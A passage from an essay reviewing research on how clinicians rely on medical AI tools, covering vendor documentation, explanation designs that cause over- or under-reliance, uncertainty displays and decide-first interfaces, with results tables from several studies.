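However, if a hospital has no committee to review the documentation, or the committee accepts the vendor's assurances, the documentation protects patients no better than a label the physician ignores. California's inquiry suggests that many hospitals were not examining their models closely, and some may have no committee able to do so. In the national survey described earlier, some hospitals had not evaluated most of their models.

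A committee also can't make every decision in advance. Epic's warning about missing blood counts is useful only if it reaches the emergency physician, not just the committee. The physician also needs to know that evidence on maternity patients is lacking.

Hospitals can have a committee read the full document, test the model and pick out the few limits that could change a decision. The software can then show physicians each limit only for the patients it affects. For a pregnant patient, for example, it could state that the developer tested the model on very few pregnant women. This follows the FDA's advice to put the most relevant facts first, and physicians read an occasional sentence instead of 31 entries for every tool.

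Documentation still depends on the vendor supplying the facts. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and require a new set with every update. Large hospitals can probably do this, and smaller ones might manage it by buying as a group. The software should also record when anyone opens the information or sees a warning, and what they do next. If ONC had required such records in 2025, it could have based its decision on how people used the attributes.

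## How badly implemented explanations prevent good use

Even a well-timed explanation can make a physician's decisions worse, by causing under-reliance on correct scores or over-reliance on wrong ones. Suppose the emergency physician's X-ray model gives a score of 0.82 to a patient who has pneumonia, but the heat map highlights a shoulder. The physician concludes that the model is broken and dismisses the correct score. The next patient has heart failure, and the model again gives 0.82. This time the map highlights the lower lung, where a radiologist might well look for pneumonia, so the physician trusts the high score and prescribes antibiotics.

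Fixing one of these failures can worsen the other. If the hospital responds to the wrongly prescribed antibiotics by telling physicians to distrust the software, they will also dismiss more of the correct scores.

### Both failures in one experiment

Clinicians can make both mistakes with the same system. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five experts had scored the drugs for each patient, from 0 for a poor choice to 1 for the best. The clinicians worked alone in some cases, and in others saw recommendations that the researchers had written to look like a model's output. Two in three recommendations were right, so always taking the top one would have averaged 0.667. The clinicians averaged 0.357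 alone and 0.356 with the recommendations.

The researchers also varied the explanation. Some recommendations had none, and some had only a generic note that recommendations were based on patients' diagnosis codes. Others came with four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the model, or with prescribing rules, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

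| Average score (0.357 unaided) | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Empty explanation | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Most of the loss came from under-reliance. Even when the top recommendation was the experts' first choice, clinicians scored below 0.4 on average, and no explanation changed that significantly. Wrong advice lowered their scores below their unaided level. They scored lowest when it came with facts from the patient's history, the only kind of explanation for which the drop was statistically significant. However, wrong advice with no explanation caused a drop about three-fifths as large, so the advice itself did more harm than the facts.

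Such a list can be entirely accurate and still omit the reason not to prescribe the drug. In one case, the wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with hypertensive heart disease, for whom guidelines favour other drugs.

### Answering a question nobody asked

Designers usually explain what their method can calculate, which may not be what the expert wants to know. AICare, a program used at hospitals in China, estimates the risk that a dialysis patient will die within a year, or that a woman carrying more than one baby will give birth too early. It plots the patient's risk from visit to visit, lists the measurements that most influenced it, and compares the patient with others. A language model then writes a summary with advice. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) asked 16 clinicians, from medical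 students to chief physicians, to assess five patients using AICare and five using an ordinary record.

Obstetricians plan care by the week of pregnancy, so one who found the written advice poorly integrated with clinical practice would have preferred an explicit risk at fixed points, such as 28 or 34 weeks. A senior kidney specialist called the advice "boilerplate". Another obstetrician thought the comparison with other patients would mainly help engineers checking the model. These features would suit a researcher or developer, but they did not help an obstetrician decide what to do at a given week.

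### Too much to read

An explanation also takes attention away from the patient. Several clinicians found AICare's risk chart messy or overwhelming when it showed many measurements at once. They rated the system's usability at only 64 out of 100 on average. One suggested enlarging the main curve, which most of them valued.

Busy users may skip a long explanation, in which case it can neither help nor mislead them. A study of hospital shift planning found that short explanations can fail too.

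### A reason that replaces checking

Ward managers usually plan nurses' shifts four to ten weeks ahead. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, built a prototype that forecasts how much care patients will need and how many staff will be absent, then suggests changes to the plan, such as giving a particular nurse the day off when a shift has too many staff. Twelve ward managers or assistant managers and four nurses at a German hospital tried it while wearing eye-tracking glasses. They accepted or rejected twelve suggestions, six of which came with a short explanation, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

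| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, out of six (mean) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in the decision, out of 7 (mean) | 5.69 | 5.75 |
| Share of viewing time spent on the suggestions (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of viewing time spent on the schedule (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |

Eleven participants found the explanations meaningful and useful, and five said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. But acceptance, confidence and scores on a trust questionnaire did not change significantly. Participants did spend a larger share of their time looking at the suggestions and a smaller share looking at the schedule, where they could have checked whether a suggestion made sense.

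Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the explanations replaced checking and mainly served as reassurance. This would be harmful if a suggestion had a fault that was visible only in the schedule. Participants said that a person has to check the plan because colleagues have many individual wishes, and the software had no information about those. A planner who read "reduction of overstaffing" and did not check the schedule could approve a change that was efficient but unfair.

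The share of time participants spent on the schedule may have fallen simply because they also had text to read, and the change in the number of seconds they spent on it was not reliable. The study also did not score the suggestions as good or bad, so it is unknown whether less checking led to worse plans. With 16 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect on acceptance.

A simple rule-based program produced the suggestions, and each explanation named the problem that the suggested change reduced most, so unfaithful explanations cannot account for the result. Poor presentation may account for part of it, since three participants never noticed the explanations and others thought there was too much text. The explanations may also have covered the wrong thing. Nine participants asked for reasons behind the forecasts, such as why the software expected many absences on a particular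 date, and the prototype gave none.

Convincing explanations can have a similar effect in medicine. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of six clinicians in which explanations based on medical features and typical examples raised confidence in the model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones.

### Pointing to the wrong place

A misplaced explanation tends to make users rely too little on the system. Ud Din and colleagues compare three small studies of radiologists reading MRI scans of the prostate. In one, ten radiologists rated every feature attribution method poorly and trusted the system less, mainly because the maps did not mark the lesions accurately. In a companion study, such maps did not help ten radiologists detect lesions. In the third, seven radiologists used interactive explanations expressed in clinical concepts, and their understanding, trust and scoring of lesions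 improved. The studies also differ in design, which may account for part of the contrast.

The radiologists were right to object to maps that missed the lesion, but a misplaced map is weak evidence that the prediction is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues found that the hottest point of a heat map on chest X-rays often missed disease that was present, and that the maps gave little sign of which flagged findings were wrong. A radiologist who rejected every finding with a misplaced map would therefore reject many correct ones. A hospital that knows its maps are unreliable would do better to switch them off than to train radiologists to ignore them.

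### Conflict with clinical reasoning

Experts also compare an explanation with what they know about the disease. A chief physician distrusted AICare when it gave great weight to cystatin C, a blood marker of kidney function, in a situation where medical knowledge suggested otherwise. Another saw that the written summary flagged "digestive system disease" for a patient whose record showed none, and said doctors cannot trust a conclusion that contradicts clinical common sense.

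But disagreement between a model and a clinician can also be useful. A kidney specialist who usually watched albumin and potassium noticed that AICare emphasised sodium and parathyroid hormone. The specialist said the difference "opened up my thinking" and would be a reason to consult the literature. Zhu and colleagues conclude that clinicians learn from a disagreement only if the model's reasons seem medically plausible. Relying on plausibility is risky, because some true patterns look absurd at first. For example, the pneumonia model gave patients with asthma a low risk of death because the extra care they received had lowered their risk.

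Clinicians who disagree with part of the advice don't have to reject all of it. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud as they treated patients with sepsis, using real records and a model called the AI Clinician. Its advice has two parts, a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor. The clinicians fell into four groups:

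- Some ignored the advice in every decision.
- Some relied on at least part of it in every decision.
- Some considered it each time, and either accepted or overrode it as a whole.
- Some negotiated with it, choosing which parts to follow, adjust or postpone.

Explanations made the clinicians more confident in the AI and in their own decisions, but did not appear to change how often they agreed with it. Counting agreements and disagreements would also miss the negotiators, who follow only part of the advice. For example, a physician might give the suggested fluid but half the suggested vasopressor. Whether this is appropriate reliance depends on which part of the advice was right.

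### Is the model at fault, or the explanation?

A clinician who loses trust in a system usually can't tell whether the prediction or the explanation has failed. When AICare flagged a digestive disease, the error was in the summary, which a separate language model writes after the risk model has finished. The hospital could remove the summary and keep the risk score.

The AI Clinician's problems lie mainly in its model. It sorts each patient's condition, as recorded every four hours, into one of 750 groups, then picks one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Two patients whom a physician would treat very differently can be put in the same group. Critics have also pointed out that its recommendations often depart from bedside clinicians' best understanding, possibly because of bias in the method its developers used to evaluate it. A clearer explanation would make these problems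 easier to see but would not fix them, and a physician who then rejected the advice might well be right.

In the cystatin C case, the model may have found a real pattern or learned a quirk of its training data, or the explanation may have exaggerated the marker's influence. Explanations can also be unstable. In *AI Triage in Primary Care*, an opinion article on software that sorts patients by urgency, Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2026) warn that nearly identical patients should not receive inconsistent reasons. If they do, physicians may lose faith in the model even when its scores are stable.

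A hospital can separate these faults by measuring the accuracy of the model alone, then of physicians given only its advice, and then of physicians given both the advice and the explanation. If physicians do worse only when the explanation is added, the explanation is at fault. In the antidepressant experiment, wrong advice lowered scores even without an explanation, so redesigning the explanation could have prevented only part of the drop.

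### Does less prescriptive advice protect judgment?

In *Designing for Complementarity*, Rubegni, Ayoub and colleagues (2024) think the problem begins with the recommendation itself. They describe a paradox in which opacity discourages physicians from using AI, explanations can backfire, and recommendations without explanations don't seem to work either. They propose that software should support a physician's own diagnostic reasoning without recommending anything. Their prototype for thyroid disease shows which measurements matter, what would change the result, and similar past cases. They developed it with eight people, including two clinicians, and did not test whether it improves diagnosis.

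The idea is that physicians who have to choose for themselves will think harder and catch more of the model's mistakes. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues tested one version of this on 228 American critical care physicians in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026). Their model finds the 100 most similar moments in past patients' records, groups them by the treatment given, and favours the treatment followed by the fewest deaths. On the records of 6,928 patients, its choices seemed better overall than those of the treating clinicians, but the advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case.

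The experiment used six complex cases based on real patients. For each case, physicians chose from 14 to 16 treatment plans, all of which a panel of five experts had rated in advance. A choice counted as optimal if it had the panel's highest rating for that patient. Each physician saw one randomly chosen format of advice and also decided one case without advice.

| What the physician saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
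|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No AI advice | 47.1% | – |

Physicians did not perform significantly differently with any format than without AI, so the experiment does not show that a single recommendation helps. But contrary to what the idea predicts, physicians given a single recommendation did significantly better than those told which options to avoid, the least prescriptive format.

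The single recommendation was usually poor, and physicians often improved on it. When it was poor, 38.8% of their choices were one step away from it, for example with the same fluid but one more vasopressor, compared with 25.5% among unaided physicians. When it was good, 21.3% of their choices were one step away, compared with 48.7% among unaided physicians. Only the decrease after good advice was statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two changes was also significant. After poor advice, plans one step away were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

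The recommendation still caused some over-reliance. Physicians chose exactly the recommended plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without AI, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the plan was poor.

With the other formats, physicians showed fewer signs of correcting the advice. Those shown options to consider chose a listed plan in 38.5% of decisions, up from 15.6%, whether the list was good or poor. Those shown options to avoid rejected the listed plans even when one of them was a good treatment. In written comments, some physicians said opposing options were frustrating, and 23 of those shown what to avoid would have preferred to see what to do. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a single recommendation left physicians more attention for the patient. One physician reported spending more time on a case because it felt as if somebody was watching.

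The result applies to difficult cases in which the model was often wrong. The experiment could not measure patients' survival, so it used the panel's ratings instead. It compared formats of advice, all of which named treatments, and did not test explanations. A system like the thyroid prototype, which offers evidence for the physician's own hypotheses, may work differently. Until somebody tests such a system, designers have no good reason to assume that withholding a recommendation makes physicians more careful.

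### Repair by showing uncertainty

Researchers often propose fixes that nobody has tested in the setting where they would be used. Alamoudi and colleagues recommend brief reasons, signs of uncertainty and prompts to override the software in risky cases. They also cite a review of 22 studies of AI triage, none of which used real patient data from general practice.

The shift-planning study tested a way of showing uncertainty, with poor results. The prototype drew its forecasts as a line, and one version added a shaded band that was wider on days when the forecast was less certain. Participants identified the days that needed action almost perfectly, scoring 0.94 to 0.96 out of 1, but they scored between 0.28 and 0.50 when asked which days were the most or least uncertain. Many looked at the band's highest or lowest point instead of its width, even after reading a note on how to interpret it.

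Average confidence fell from 5.00 to 3.94 out of 7 when the uncertainty band appeared. Lower confidence would be an improvement if people became more cautious on the uncertain days, but people who misread the band cannot do that. One person asked what to do with the uncertainty. Another suggested scheduling spare staff on days when absences were hard to predict, a suggestion that software could make itself.

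The psychologists at the Danish clinic responded better to a plot of how much a prediction varied. Kelly and colleagues report that the plot supported the psychologists' trust because it matched the ambiguity they expect in such decisions, but did not test whether it improved the decisions. Stating uncertainty as a frequency, such as "wrong in 3 of 10 cases like this", may be easier to use. Rollwagen and colleagues cite an experiment on skin cancer screening in which this format helped people adjust how much they relied on the AI. Uncertainty is worth showing if users can read it and know what to do about it, both of which a hospital can check in an afternoon.

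### Repair by giving users evidence to check

AICare's designers took this approach. Clinicians could select a point on the risk curve and see the measurements behind it. They reported less mental effort with AICare than with the ordinary record (42 versus 47 out of 100) and more confidence (3.71 versus 3.29 out of 5). Both differences were statistically significant.

Zhu and colleagues could compare accuracy for eight clinicians. It rose from 62.5% to 72.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy rose from 56% to 80% for the five senior clinicians and fell from 73% to 60% for the three junior ones, but neither change was significant. The evidence for the confidence is therefore stronger than the evidence for any gain in accuracy that would justify it. The study also compared using the AI with using no AI, so it cannot show what the checkable evidence added to the score.

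In screen recordings, senior clinicians inspected points on the curve more than three times as often as junior ones, although the analysis included only three junior clinicians. Evidence protects only the people who check it, so junior staff may benefit less even though they may have the most need to check. Even so, checkable evidence is better supported than most remedies, because it also reduced over-reliance in the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where the researchers could count mistakes.

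### Deciding first, arguing both sides, and training

Another fix is to make users commit to a decision before they see the advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with making users wait for the advice or ask for it. The 199 participants, who were not medical experts, had to choose healthier ingredients for meals. These designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A hospital that chose software by user satisfaction would probably reject those designs.

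Having users decide before they see the AI result does little to reduce under-reliance. The radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed already formed their own opinion first, and in two of the three departments they seldom changed it after seeing the result. Deciding first therefore suits a hospital whose staff accept AI results too often, but it could worsen under-reliance where staff accept them too rarely.

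Arguments for and against each diagnosis might help with both failures, since they give the user reasons to accept or reject it. The main evidence is the experiment by Cabitza and colleagues described earlier, which was encouraging but had only ten participants. The sepsis physicians' frustration with opposing options suggests that two-sided advice can be tiring, especially in an emergency.

General knowledge of AI may not be the right training to give users before they start using a system. In the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. Clinicians with more familiarity were also more confident and slightly less accurate, and they rated the recommendations as more helpful. The clinicians rated their own familiarity,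 so these associations don't show what a training course would do.

General training also leaves room for over-reliance. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with physicians who had all taken a course on AI. Those who received a language model's suggestions with deliberate errors diagnosed less accurately than those who received correct ones. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether they would have done even worse. Specific instruction seems more promising. For example, Google's team told pathologists which grades of prostate cancer its assistant judged better than they did.

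### Systems that clinicians accept without much explanation

Some systems have won acceptance by other means. *Sepsis Watch* is a deep learning system that warns of sepsis. According to *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, paid for its development and first introduced it in the adult emergency department. Sivaraman and colleagues (2023) note that clinicians at first had mixed feelings about Sepsis Watch and a similar system, TREWS, but came to accept both.

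They suggest three possible reasons. Developers could test the warnings rigorously, because the record eventually shows which patients had sepsis. The systems helped staff coordinate and decide whom to see first, but left treatment to the clinicians. And clinicians who distrusted a warning could easily ignore it. None of these involves explaining why a particular patient's score is high. A physician can check a warning by examining the patient and ordering tests, but has no comparable way to check a recommended dose.

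Getting clinicians to accept a system is a modest achievement if they can freely ignore it. Sivaraman and colleagues also note that early warning systems for sepsis have generally not changed treatment or patients' outcomes, perhaps because the warnings often contain no information that is both new and useful. Adding explanations doesn't guarantee that a system will affect decisions. Ud Din and colleagues describe an emergency department where 45 physicians received predictions from an accurate model, with heat maps, while reading chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19, but did not change their diagnoses.
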